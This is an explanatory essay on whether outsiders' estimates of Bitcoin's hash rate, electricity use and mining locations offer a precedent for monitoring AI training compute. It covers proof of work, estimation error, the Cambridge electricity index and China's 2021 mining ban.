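# Bitcoin's public hash rate as a precedent for monitoring AI training compute

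## What a hash rate and a training run are, and what it means to observe them

Bitcoin is a digital currency that has run since 2009 without a bank or company at its centre. Computers around the world compete to add entries to its public ledger, the blockchain, by performing vast numbers of repetitive calculations. The network's hash rate is the combined speed of these computers, which was about 10^21 calculations per second in February 2026 (Cook, *Bitcoin mining difficulty*, 2026). Anyone with a copy of the ledger can estimate the hash rate without asking the machines' owners.

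Companies that build artificial intelligence also do computing on a very large scale. The total computing that goes into making one AI model is called its training compute. Governments have begun to write this number into law, but no public ledger records it. Bitcoin is a possible precedent because outsiders measure the computing of that entire industry without its help. How well the precedent applies depends on what a hash rate and a training run are, and on what an outsider can see of each.

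### Hashes, blocks and mining

A hash function turns any piece of data, such as a word or a file, into an output of fixed length called a hash. Bitcoin uses SHA-256, whose output can be read as a number between 0 and 2^256 − 1. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing even one character produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows how to predict a hash without computing it.

This makes a guessing game possible. Suppose a function gives outputs from 0 to 999, and the task is to find a word whose output is below a target of 10. Ten of the thousand outputs qualify, so one guess in a hundred succeeds on average, and no strategy beats guessing at random. Checking a winning word takes one run of the function. With a target of 1, the search takes a thousand guesses on average, but the check still takes one run. A result like this, which is hard to find but easy to check, is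 called a proof of work.

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example using SHA-256. A computer put a number after the word "blockchain" and raised it by one at a time until the hash began with six zeros (in a notation where each digit has sixteen possible values). This took a fairly old machine 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds. Finding a hash with seven zeros took the same machine 934,224,175 guesses and an hour and 18 minutes. Both searches ran at about 200,000 guesses per second, which was the computer's hash rate. On average, the two tasks take about 17 million and 268 million guesses, so the first search was lucky and the second took more than three times as long as average. Because luck evens out over many searches, a long series of winning hashes is strong evidence of how much work went into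 finding them, while a single one is weak evidence.

*Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper by the currency's pseudonymous inventor, Nakamoto, uses this game to record payments. People broadcast their payments to the network. A competing computer gathers recent payments into a block, then adds the hash of the previous block and a number it can vary, called the nonce. It tries one nonce after another until the block's hash falls below the target. When it succeeds, it broadcasts the block, the other computers check the proof with one hash, and they all move on to the next block. Since every block contains the hash of the one before, anyone who alters an old block must redo the work for that block and every block after it.

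This activity is called mining, and people do it for money. Since April 2024, the winner of each block has received 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). Miners first used ordinary laptops, then graphics cards, and since 2013 they have used chips designed only for mining. Most join mining pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the rewards. Nobody has to register or give a name, and the Congressional Research Service says the exact number of devices on the network is unknown.

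The target changes over time, and a number called the difficulty describes its current level. Bitcoin Wiki's *Difficulty* defines it as the highest target the rules allow divided by the current target, so a lower target means a higher difficulty. At difficulty 1, a block takes about 2^32 (4.3 billion) hashes on average, and at difficulty D it takes D times as many. The network's software resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or two weeks at the intended pace of one block every ten minutes. If those blocks took less than two weeks, the difficulty rises in proportion, and if they took longer, it falls. The difficulty therefore follows the network's hash rate with a delay, so an outsider can estimate the hash rate from the ledger.

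### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network. Its weights, or parameters, are a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the search for good weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass) and measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones. They then work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), shift the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat the process with the next batch.

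Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a large training run as hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months to perform thousands or millions of these updates. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, write that advanced systems require tens of thousands of chips. The chips need fast links because they all work on the same set of weights. Miners don't need such links because one guess doesn't affect the next.

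Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. It needs only forward passes and does not change the weights. Training and inference tend to look different to someone who can see the data traffic. Chips that serve customers need a constant internet connection to them, as Heim and colleagues point out, whereas a training run mostly reads data stored on site. But the same chips can do either job, and the boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, which is inference done for the purpose of training. Developers also now let models compute for longer before answering, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls widespread. A figure for training compute leaves all of that work out.

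### The hardware formula

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the rate, operations per second. Manufacturers state a peak rate for each chip, and real jobs fall well short of it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of the peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts it at 30–50% for large training runs. The total then follows:

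training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for companies that supply AI models, applies this to a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. That is the same as 1,000 chips for 370 hours, or about 15 days. At 50% utilisation:

1,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 1,332,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

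At 30% utilisation the answer would be 4.0 × 10^23. So an outsider who knew the chips and hours exactly but had to guess the utilisation could still be off by two-thirds.

A second method avoids that guess. For the most common kind of language model, the total is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, because each parameter requires about two operations per token on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. This method requires knowing the model's size and the amount of training data, and Epoch AI prefers it when those details are available.

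Even someone with full access has to decide which operations to count. Chips often repeat a calculation during training because repeating it is easier than storing the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration may still be honest, because the European Commission lets companies leave such repeats out of the legal total, along with failed experiments whose results they throw away. But the Commission does count the computing used to generate training data for private use, including samples the company discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts.

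A hash rate is a speed, while training compute is the total computation used for one job. To calculate that total from a speed, an observer must know when the job began and ended and which chips worked on it. Observers of Bitcoin don't need this information because the whole network is doing a single job that never ends. Hashes also can't be converted into floating-point operations, the unit of training compute, because SHA-256 works only on whole numbers.

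### Why governments want the number

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability, which is harder to measure. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so a threshold can pick out the models that deserve closer attention, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and may pose large-scale risks. Its developer must notify the authorities within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The largest training runs have since far exceeded the threshold. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP.

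Training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's ability because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level. Heim and colleagues, who favour using compute as a policy tool, concede that this makes any fixed level of ability harder to detect over time.

Calls in 2026 to pace frontier development, the building of the most capable models, give the number a second use. An agreement to slow down is of little use to a company or country that cannot tell whether its rivals are complying. Shavit wrote in 2023 that competitors might all prefer to spend more time on testing but still race because none can check on the others.

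### Five questions about observability

Observability is how far an outsider can learn the amount, location, owner and purpose of computing without relying on the operator's word. It differs from two related terms that are common in the policy literature. Heim and colleagues use "visibility" to mean an understanding of who develops and uses compute-intensive AI and how. A government might gain visibility simply by making companies fill in a form, but a form alone does not provide observability. Scher and Thiergart use "verification" to mean a way of gaining confidence that another party is following agreed rules, whereas observability does not require any rules.

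It also comes in degrees, and a source of evidence can be excellent in one respect and useless in another. Five questions separate the respects:

1. What quantity does an observer see? Hashes, megawatts at a site's meter, chips in a building and the FLOP of one training run are all measures of computing, but to get from one to another takes assumptions, of which utilisation is only the most familiar.
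2. Who produces the evidence? It may be the operator, or someone with less of a stake in the answer, such as an electricity supplier or a stranger with a satellite photograph.
3. How costly is the evidence to fake? Nobody can forge a hash below Bitcoin's target more cheaply than by doing the work. A false figure in a company report costs nothing to write, though it may cost a good deal if someone finds out.
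4. Does the evidence cover everyone? A survey covers those who answer it, and a legal threshold covers those above it. Whoever wants to hide will try to be in neither group.
5. Does the evidence identify individual operators and their purposes? A total for a whole network can be accurate without revealing the name of one participant. Purpose is harder still in AI, since training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware, as Shavit observes, and differ at most in code and data.

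The strongest argument from the comparison with Bitcoin is that if outsiders can measure miners' computing, they should also be able to measure AI companies' computing. Mining and training both use physical chips that someone must buy, house and supply with power. Bitcoin's miners are scattered across many countries and need not give their names, and some have good reason to stay out of sight. There is still a running public estimate of their combined computing, with no inspectors and no reporting law. Frontier training happens in fewer and larger buildings, on chips from a handful of suppliers.

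The objection is that miners can be measured only because they must publish their proofs to get paid, and because anyone can check those proofs with very little computation. AI developers earn nothing by publishing a record of their computing, and their work is not as easy to check. For inference, *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) estimates that checking an answer takes about as much computation as producing it again. On this view, Bitcoin's openness comes from its payment rules, and an industry without those rules will not become open by using many chips.

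## Bitcoin's hash rate, estimated from the blockchain

Nobody measures Bitcoin's hash rate directly, and *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (Bowden, Keeler and colleagues, 2018) treats it as an unknown to be estimated. Every estimate based on the blockchain uses two numbers in each block's header: the difficulty at which a miner found the block and the time at which the miner claims to have built it.

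### From blocks to a rate

Imagine someone who hears a bell whenever a hidden player throws a six. After 100 bells in an hour, the listener can say that the player threw the die about 600 times, without having seen a single throw. Blocks work like the bells. At difficulty D, a block takes D × 2^32 hashes on average, so if miners find n blocks in T seconds, the hash rate H is roughly:

H = (n × D × 2^32) / T

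If the difficulty changes partway through, the observer calculates D × 2^32 for each block and adds up the results. Anyone who runs Bitcoin Core, the most common version of the network's software, can do this calculation with one command, which uses the last 120 blocks by default.

The difficulty reset makes the sum even simpler. After every 2,016 blocks, the software multiplies the old difficulty by 1,209,600 (the number of seconds in two weeks) and divides by the seconds those blocks really took. Put that into the formula with n = 2,016, and the old difficulty and the elapsed time both drop out:

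H = (new difficulty × 2^32) / 600

The new difficulty is therefore the average hash rate of the period just ended, expressed in other units. It is a guide to the next two weeks only if miners carry on as before.

The reset of 27 November 2026 shows the two formulas agreeing. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives the details from the site's own copy of the blockchain. The 2,016 blocks before the reset took 13.0 days, or 9 minutes and 18 seconds each, and the difficulty rose from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion. From the old difficulty and the elapsed time:

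2,016 × 134.82 × 10^12 × 2^32 / 1,124,040 seconds ≈ 1.039 × 10^21 hashes per second

From the new difficulty alone:

145.09 × 10^12 × 2^32 / 600 ≈ 1.039 × 10^21 hashes per second

Both come to about 1,039 EH/s. This is the average for 14 to 27 November, although the site lists it under "from 27 Nov".

### Luck and the averaging window

Each hash is an independent try with a minute chance of success. The time between blocks therefore follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean of ten minutes. Even after an hour without a block, the expected wait is still another ten minutes. Averaging over n blocks divides the relative error by √n, so the error is 100% for one block, about 8% for a day's 144 blocks, and 2.2% for the 2,016 blocks of a difficulty period.

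An estimate based on a single block can be far from the true hash rate. On 26 November 2026, the network went 98 minutes and 19 seconds without a block, according to a Taiwanese news story, 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). For that block, the formula gives 98 EH/s, less than a tenth of the period's average, but this could have happened without any machine stopping. When blocks average ten minutes, chance alone should produce a gap that long about once every four months, and this was the longest since July. A quick block makes the estimate too high. Lopp, in *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, got 4,470 EH/s from a single block in 2023, when the last 1,000 blocks gave 342 EH/s.

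In *Correcting the error in getnetworkhashrateps* (2025), zawy and sipa, two contributors to a developers' forum, calculated that the formula also overstates a steady hash rate by a factor of n/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of blocks. The formula divides by the elapsed time, so a time that is short by chance raises the estimate more than one that is long by chance lowers it. The excess is a negligible 0.05% over 2,016 blocks, but 100% over two blocks.

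An observer can use the same arithmetic to judge whether a change in hash rate is real. BTC Mining Markets puts the average at 965 EH/s for the 15.4 days up to 14 November 2026 and 1,038 EH/s for the following 13 days. Each figure has an error of 2.2%, so the difference between them has an error of about 3.1%. The rise of 7.6% is 2.4 times that error. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in fifty comparisons, so miners had very probably switched on more machines.

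In *Hunting the Real Bitcoin Network Hashrate*, Lopp tested estimates from the blockchain against figures from mining pools. Pools know their members' speed fairly precisely because members keep sending in partial solutions, and many pools publish the total. The pool Braiins had collected these totals every few minutes. Lopp took their sum as the true hash rate for part of 2022 and 2023, and measured how far the blockchain estimates were from it. If luck were the only source of error, the average miss would be about 0.8 times the standard error. The table compares this prediction with Lopp's results.

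| Window | Blocks | Standard error from luck | Average miss predicted from luck | Average miss found by Lopp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Core's default | 120 | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| One day | 144 | 8.3% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Three days | 432 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Seven days | 1,008 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

For averaging windows of up to a day, almost all the error comes from luck in how quickly miners find blocks. Lopp attributes the additional error over longer windows to lag. A seven-day average describes the network as it was three and a half days earlier, and miners were constantly adding machines. The error was smallest with a window of around 1,100 blocks and grew with longer ones. Lopp reduced it to 3.4% by blending short and long windows, though with a formula fitted to less than a year of data.

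Lopp had to assume that the pools reported honestly, since nobody can verify each pool's figure. But the close match over short windows would be unlikely if their combined total had been far off. Outsiders can therefore use the blockchain to check operators' self-reported figures, at least in total.

The averaging window also explains why published "peak" hash rates disagree. If the true rate stayed at 850 EH/s for a year, one-day estimates would still pass 1,000 EH/s on six or seven days, while seven-day estimates would almost never do so. TheEnergyMag (2025) warned in June 2025 that a one-day spike did not show that the network had passed 1,000 EH/s. Many charts do not state their window, as Lopp complains, so two sites can report different records from the same blocks. The difficulty gives a steadier record. Its highest value up to November 2026 was 155.97 trillion, set on 29 October 2025,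 according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). That corresponds to an average of 1,116 EH/s over the preceding difficulty period.

### Bad clocks and lost blocks

Nakamoto's calculations effectively assume that blocks arrive at random around a constant average rate. Bowden and colleagues tested this assumption on the blocks up to late 2017 and rejected it. Miners had found an average of 6.4 blocks an hour since the start, instead of the intended six, because the hash rate kept growing and the difficulty lagged about two weeks behind. Successive 2,016-block difficulty periods also depend on each other, since a lucky run of quick blocks in one raises the difficulty in the next. These departures matter much more for predicting when blocks will arrive than for estimating the hash rate, because the formula uses the actual difficulty and elapsed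 time.

The timestamps are harder to deal with, because miners write them. The network accepts any time later than the median of the previous 11 blocks and no more than two hours in the future. Of the first 500,000 blocks, Bowden and colleagues found 13,618 with a timestamp earlier than that of the block before, which is impossible if the clocks are right. About 1,000 of these were more than ten minutes earlier. They suspect that some miners enter false times on purpose, perhaps because changing the timestamp is another way to get a new hash to try.

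A false timestamp has little effect on an estimate over a long window. If the last timestamp is two hours out, a one-day estimate shifts by about 8% and an estimate over a full difficulty period by 0.6%. Errors in the timestamps between the first and last have no effect, because the formula uses only those two. Observers can also log when blocks reach their own computers, but these logs don't cover blocks that arrived before the logging began.

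Some honest work never gets into the blockchain. When two miners find a block at nearly the same moment, the network ends up building on one and discarding the other, along with the hashes behind it. Barucca, Campajola and Xu (2024), in *How the interplay between power concentration, competition, and propagation affects the resource…*, show that the chance of such a fork is close to the time a block takes to spread divided by the average time between blocks, and lower if a few miners dominate. They estimate that a block reaches 90% of the network in about two seconds, which implies a fork for at most one block in 300. The hash rate formula therefore misses a fraction of a percent of the hashing. *A General Difficulty Control Algorithm for Proof-of-Work Based Blockchains* (2020) calls its result the "nominal" hash rate because an observer has access to neither the actual rate nor the delays.

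### Who found the block

Most pools identify their blocks by putting a short text tag such as "/F2Pool/" in the transaction that pays them the block reward, and they tend to reuse the same payment addresses. An observer can therefore estimate a pool's hash rate by multiplying its share of blocks by the network's hash rate. For one week in early October 2026, Hashrate Index's *Top Bitcoin Mining Pools* attributes 268 blocks, or 26.6% of the total, to the pool Foundry USA and 29 to OCEAN, a smaller pool. Another 14 blocks had no known owner.

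Chance affects estimates of these shares more than estimates of the total. A miner with 1% of the hash rate finds about 20 blocks in a difficulty period, give or take 4.5, so an estimate of its hash rate is typically off by 22%. Hashrate Index lists OCEAN at 28.8 EH/s, but that estimate is based on only 29 blocks, so the error is about 5 EH/s either way. A miner with 0.1% finds an average of two blocks per period and finds none in one period out of seven or eight.

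Estimating a pool's share of the hash rate over the wrong dates can create a false alarm. sorukumar (2026), in *Consecutive Block Patterns Don't Match What Hashrate Predicts*, reported that the pool Foundry had found seven or more blocks in a row 33 times since 2021, when about ten such runs would be expected from its average share of 24%. Such an excess might mean that a pool was withholding blocks to gain an advantage. But another forum member pointed out that Foundry's share was already close to 30% when the first of these runs occurred, in November 2022. The chance of seven in a row depends on the seventh power of the share, so a run is almost five times as likely at 30% as at 24%. With the corrected share, Foundry's runs were 1.19 times as frequent as expected, which luck can explain.

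The tags are also self-reported, and nobody checks them. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, the pseudonymous developer 0xB10C (2025) describes several small pools that seem to pass on work prepared by AntPool, the second-largest pool, and put their own names on the blocks. Going by tags, AntPool had about 19% of the hash rate in April 2025, but together with its suspected partners it had more than 30%. The group had about 40% in 2024. People found the evidence for this outside the blockchain, by comparing the jobs that pools were sending to their members. Missing tags also cause confusion. According to MEXC's *Behind the 'Bitcoin lottery' myth*, people on social media attributed two untagged blocks in early 2026 to a lucky individual, until NiceHash, a company that trades in hash power, confirmed that it had mined them in a test.

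A pool can prove that a block is its own by signing a message with the secret key that controls the reward, which is stronger evidence than a tag. Ozisik, Bissias and Levine (2017) note this option in *Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains*.

The blockchain can identify mining pools, but not the miners inside them or how many there are. A company that runs 50,000 machines and mines through Foundry can't be identified separately, because every block it finds carries Foundry's tag and pays Foundry's address. 0xB10C calculates that six pools, with AntPool and its partners counted as one, produced more than 95% of blocks.

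### Hash values and status reports

Counting blocks ignores how far each winning hash fell below the target. The lower the hashes that miners have found, the more tries they have probably made, and Ozisik and colleagues use this to estimate the hash rate of the whole network or of one miner. In the forum discussion, zawy gives a very simple version. Rank all the hashes from the lowest up, pick the one in place k, and the total number of hashes ever computed is roughly:

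2^256 × (k − 1) / (the k-th lowest hash)

This method needs neither the difficulty nor the timestamps, but sipa found that its error is about 1/√k, practically the same as from counting k blocks. A winning hash is equally likely to lie anywhere below the target, however many tries came before it, so its exact value gives no information about the hash rate beyond the fact that it won. sipa believes that the ordinary formula, once corrected for its small upward bias, has the lowest error of any unbiased method.

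A better estimate requires seeing more hashes, including ones that did not win a block. Ozisik and colleagues propose that miners publish status reports. Every few seconds or minutes, a miner would broadcast the block header that gave its lowest hash since the last report. This hash would usually be too high to win a block, but low enough that finding it would take a great many tries, and anyone could check it by computing one hash. If these lowest hashes average V, the miner is making about 2^256 / V tries per reporting interval.

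They tested the idea on a simulated network with ten miners, over a window of about eight blocks. Estimates from blocks alone missed the true rate by 35% on average. The error fell rapidly as more miners reported every 15 seconds. The reports would use very little bandwidth, about 26 bytes a second for each listener with 20 pools reporting ten times per block.

A miner could not report more work than it had done, but it could easily report less by skipping some reports or sending a hash that was not its lowest. Ozisik and colleagues expect that comparing the reports with the blocks the miner wins would eventually expose this, but they did not calculate how long that would take. They also concede that their scheme gives miners no direct reason to take part.

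### What nodes check, and what stays hidden

The estimate is trustworthy because thousands of computers, called nodes, independently check every block before accepting it. A node confirms that the header's hash is below the target, and uses its own copy of the earlier blocks to confirm that the target is the one the rules require. It checks that the block refers to the correct previous block and that the timestamp is within the permitted range. It also checks that each payment has a valid signature and spends coins that exist and have not been spent before. If any check fails, the node rejects the block, and the miner earns nothing for it.

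This happens to honest miners too. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (0xB10C, March 2025) describes how AntPool and four other pools sent their members jobs for invalid blocks, probably because of a software bug. The members' machines did real hashing on those jobs, but none of that work could have added a block to the blockchain.

No node checks where a block came from or who owns the machines behind it. In June 2025 the estimated hash rate dropped sharply, and some commentators suspected that machines in Iran had gone offline. TheEnergyMag thought it more likely that American miners were cutting back during peak summer demand for electricity, since the steepest fall was at Foundry, a US pool. Commentators could use the blocks to estimate the size of the drop and see which pools it affected, but they had to guess where the machines were and why they had stopped.

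The blockchain also does not record which machines did the mining, although the nonces in its blocks may offer clues. Coin Metrics' *The Signal & The Nonce* estimates each machine model's market share from patterns in those nonces. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates Bitcoin's electricity use, adopted such estimates for two older models but later dropped them, explaining that problems in the nonce analysis might have overstated those machines' share. Anyone who doesn't know which machines are in use has to assume their efficiency to convert hashes into electricity use.

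Miners can also hash without leaving any mark on Bitcoin's blockchain. They may mine another currency that uses the same hash function, in which case the work appears on that currency's blockchain and an observer can add the two hash rates together. Or they may keep the blocks they find secret, to get ahead of their rivals or to reverse a payment later. Ozisik and colleagues admit that their methods "would certainly fail to detect" an attacker who set aside a third of its machines to mine in secret.

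The main deterrent to hidden hashing is financial. At the late November 2026 price, the new bitcoins in each block were worth about $187,000, and a miner who holds a block back risks losing them. The blocks are therefore strong evidence that miners did at least roughly the estimated amount of work, but only the miners' incentive to be paid suggests that they did little more. A limit on training compute would need evidence that developers stayed below a maximum, and that evidence would have to come from the developers themselves, who might gain by hiding the excess.

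## Cambridge's estimates of miners' electricity and location, and China's 2021 ban

The blockchain does not record how much electricity miners use or which country they are in. The best-known estimates of both come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge's business school. Since July 2019 it has published the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, a running estimate of the network's power demand. In May 2020 it added a map showing each country's share of the network's hash rate. In 2021 China, then the centre of the industry, banned mining, which severely tested the map.

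### From hashes to electricity

The index rests on a single multiplication:

power = hash rate × energy per hash × PUE

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses a daily average of the hash rate, which comes from the blockchain. In May 2021 it dropped a version that refreshed every 30 seconds because the real-time hash rate was too unreliable, according to its *Change Log*. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use, including cooling, divided by the electricity its computers use. The energy per hash is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on which machines miners own. The industry measures it in joules per terahash (J/TH), or joules per 10^12 hashes, so a lower figure means a more efficient machine.

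As the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains, the centre starts from a list of more than 100 machine models launched since 2013. Experts help it adjust the makers' advertised figures to real conditions. It then removes every model that would lose money, on the assumption that miners run only profitable machines. For this it needs a price for electricity, and after talking to miners around the world it settled on a constant $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. The least efficient machine that still breaks even marks the profitability threshold:

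threshold = revenue per terahash / price of one joule

In late November 2026, each block brought its finder about $187,000 in new bitcoins, and finding one took about 6.2 × 10^11 terahashes on average. Leaving out fees, a terahash therefore earned 3.0 × 10^−7 dollars. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a joule costs 1.39 × 10^−8 dollars, so the threshold was:

(3.0 × 10^−7) / (1.39 × 10^−8) ≈ 21.6 J/TH

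A miner whose machines use 30 J/TH would lose money at that electricity price and break even at 3.6 cents. Few miners switch off after one unprofitable day, so the centre averages the threshold over 14 days.

It then makes three estimates, which differ in the machines and the overhead they assume.

| Estimate | Machines that miners run | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Only the most efficient model | 1.01 |
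| Best guess | A mix of profitable models, weighted towards newer ones | 1.10 |
| Upper bound | Only the least efficient model that is still profitable | 1.20 |

The centre calls both bounds purely hypothetical. Factories could not supply every miner with the newest machine at once, and no miner would fill limited space with the worst machines.

The hash rate in the second half of November 2026, 1,039 EH/s, is 1.039 × 10^9 terahashes per second. Suppose the average machine needed 20 J/TH. With the middle PUE, the network would draw:

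1.039 × 10^9 × 20 × 1.10 ≈ 2.29 × 10^10 watts, or about 23 GW

Over a year that comes to 200 TWh. The best machines available use 12 J/TH, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). If every miner instead used those machines and had a PUE of 1.01, the same hash rate would take 12.6 GW. With the least efficient machines that are still profitable, at 21.6 J/TH, and a PUE of 1.20, it would take 26.9 GW. So an observer who knows the hash rate to within about 2% can still be uncertain about electricity use by a factor of two.

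The range can be much wider. At the end of January 2024 the index stood at 19.0 GW, with bounds of 9.1 and 44.0 GW, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). The difference in PUE explains a factor of only 1.2 in this almost fivefold gap, and the rest comes from not knowing which machines miners use. When mining pays well, the threshold rises and old, inefficient machines count as profitable again, so the estimate is least certain during a boom.

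The electricity price also affects the result. If miners paid 2.5 cents instead of five, the threshold in the example would double to 43 J/TH, and many more old machines could stay in use. Visitors to the index's website can change the price and see the effect. The model leaves out maintenance costs, which would lead miners to retire old machines sooner, and it can't include new machines that manufacturers use themselves before selling them.

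### How the machine mix changed the past

The Cambridge centre has since changed its estimate of miners' electricity use in 2021 several times, because it revised its assumptions about which machines they were using. Nobody has reason to revise the hash rate for that year by much.

At first the centre gave every profitable model of mining machine an equal share of the hash rate. In July 2021 it added Coin Metrics' nonce-based estimates for the Antminer S7 and S9, two old models from the largest manufacturer, Bitmain. In May 2022 it dropped these estimates as probably too high and went back to equal shares for the whole period it covered, but left out small manufacturers and machines more than five years old.

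Equal shares also soon proved to be a poor guess. Suppose only two models are profitable, a new one that needs 30 J/TH and a four-year-old one that needs 90. With equal shares, the average is 60 J/TH. But older machines are also slower, so supplying half the hash rate would take many more of them. The S9, from 2016, made 11.5 terahashes per second and the 2022 model S19 XP made 140, so miners would need about twelve S9s to match one S19 XP.

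The error became serious in 2021, when mining was exceptionally profitable and old machines came back above the threshold. In the index, average energy per hash rose from about 50 J/TH in October 2020 to almost 80 J/TH in February 2021, which implied that miners were plugging old equipment back in. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, gives reasons to doubt this. After China's ban, hosting space was so scarce that miners were storing even new machines in warehouses, so they were unlikely to have left old ones running in the space they had.

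Neumueller, who leads the centre's research on Bitcoin's energy use, also compared the model with sales by Canaan, one of the three big manufacturers. Machines released within the past year made up 44.8% of the hash rate Canaan sold from 2017 to 2021, but in the model they supplied only 12.1% of the network's hash rate at the end of 2021. US customs records also suggested a larger share for new machines than the model did. Neumueller converted the weight of imported mining machines into hash rate and scaled the US figure up to the world. This gave 147 EH/s of new equipment between March 2022 and March 2023, when the network grew by 131 EH/s. New machines could therefore account for all of the growth, although the scaling relied on the US share from Cambridge's own map.

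Since August 2023, the centre has given each hardware model a weight of 1 for its first year of use, which it assumes begins two months after release. The weight then falls by 0.2 each year, reaching zero after five years. In the example with two models, the weights become 1 and 0.2, and the average falls from 60 to 40 J/TH. The change cut the estimate for 2021 from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh and the estimate for 2022 from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh.

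Even the new figure for 2021 may be too high. In the revised model, machines under a year old account for 20.9% of the hash rate, still less than half their share of Canaan's sales. Neumueller was cautious because Canaan made less than a fifth of all machines sold, and because buyers need time to install new machines.

The centre has not announced another change of method. Up to January 2026, its log showed only additions to the list of machines, the last in February 2025. If newer and more efficient models are missing from the list, the index will tend to overstate consumption. At the end of 2024, the index stood at 183 TWh a year, with a hash rate of 796 EH/s and an average efficiency of 23.7 J/TH. The centre's most recent estimate, a preliminary one based on a survey of miners, is about 190 TWh a year in December 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener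 Energy Mix* (2026).

### The mining map

When a miner's machines connect to a pool's server, the pool can see their internet address, which gives a rough location. Outsiders can see where the pool's servers are, but the machines may be on another continent, so only the pools can estimate where the hashing takes place.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance mapped miners' locations using data from mining pools. Three or four pools took part at any one time, out of BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry. According to the centre's *Methodology* for the map, each pool grouped its members' IP addresses by country, worked out each country's share of its hash rate, and sent the centre only these totals, not individual addresses. The centre checked the figures against public data, combined them across pools and applied the result to the whole network. The map covers each month from September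 2019 to January 2022.

Under this arrangement, competing companies agreed to share sensitive data, and the centre did not have to keep a list of mining sites that would soon be out of date. But the pools covered only 32% to 38% of the network's hash rate, and the centre had to assume that the rest was spread across countries in the same proportions. In January 2022, when the pools covered 33% of the network, the map put the United States' share at 37.8%. The true share could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of the other miners were American, to 79%, if all of them were. The centre had some reason to expect a figure near the middle of that range, since large pools attract members from many countries. But most of the participating pools originated in China, and early versions of the map appeared to overstate China's share.

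A miner can also make its machines seem to be somewhere else by connecting through a relay, such as a virtual private network, so that the pool sees the relay's address. At one pool, a suspiciously large share of members appeared to be in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, and the centre spread their hash rate over the country's other provinces. Germany and Ireland also had persistently high shares on the map, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either.

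The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance argues that relays usually distort the map only moderately, because they slow the connection and so cost miners money. A miner that hears late about a new block wastes work on the old one, and a miner that reports a winning hash late may lose to a rival. But if a relay adds a fifth of a second in each direction, the miner loses only about 0.4 seconds out of every 600, or less than 0.1% of its revenue. That might keep a miner with nothing to hide from using a relay, but it would not deter one that risked losing its machines to the police.

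### China's ban as a test

The Chinese government banned mining in June 2021, after a crackdown that had begun the month before. The effect on the network's hash rate is plain from the difficulty resets in the blockchain. These are the monthly averages they imply, to the nearest 5 EH/s:

| Month of 2021 | Average hash rate (EH/s) |
|---|---|
| May | 165 |
| June | 120 |
| July | 100 |
| August | 120 |
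| September | 135 |
| October | 150 |
| November | 160 |
| December | 175 |

The fall was steeper than monthly averages show. From the first half of May to the first half of July, the hash rate dropped by 45%, from 179 to 98 EH/s. It recovered as miners found room for their machines abroad and new machines came into use. By March 2022 it averaged 201 EH/s, higher than before the ban.

On Cambridge's map, China's share of Bitcoin's hash rate fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to more than 20% in September. In December it was still 21%, behind the United States with 38% and ahead of Kazakhstan with 13%, according to the Congressional Research Service.

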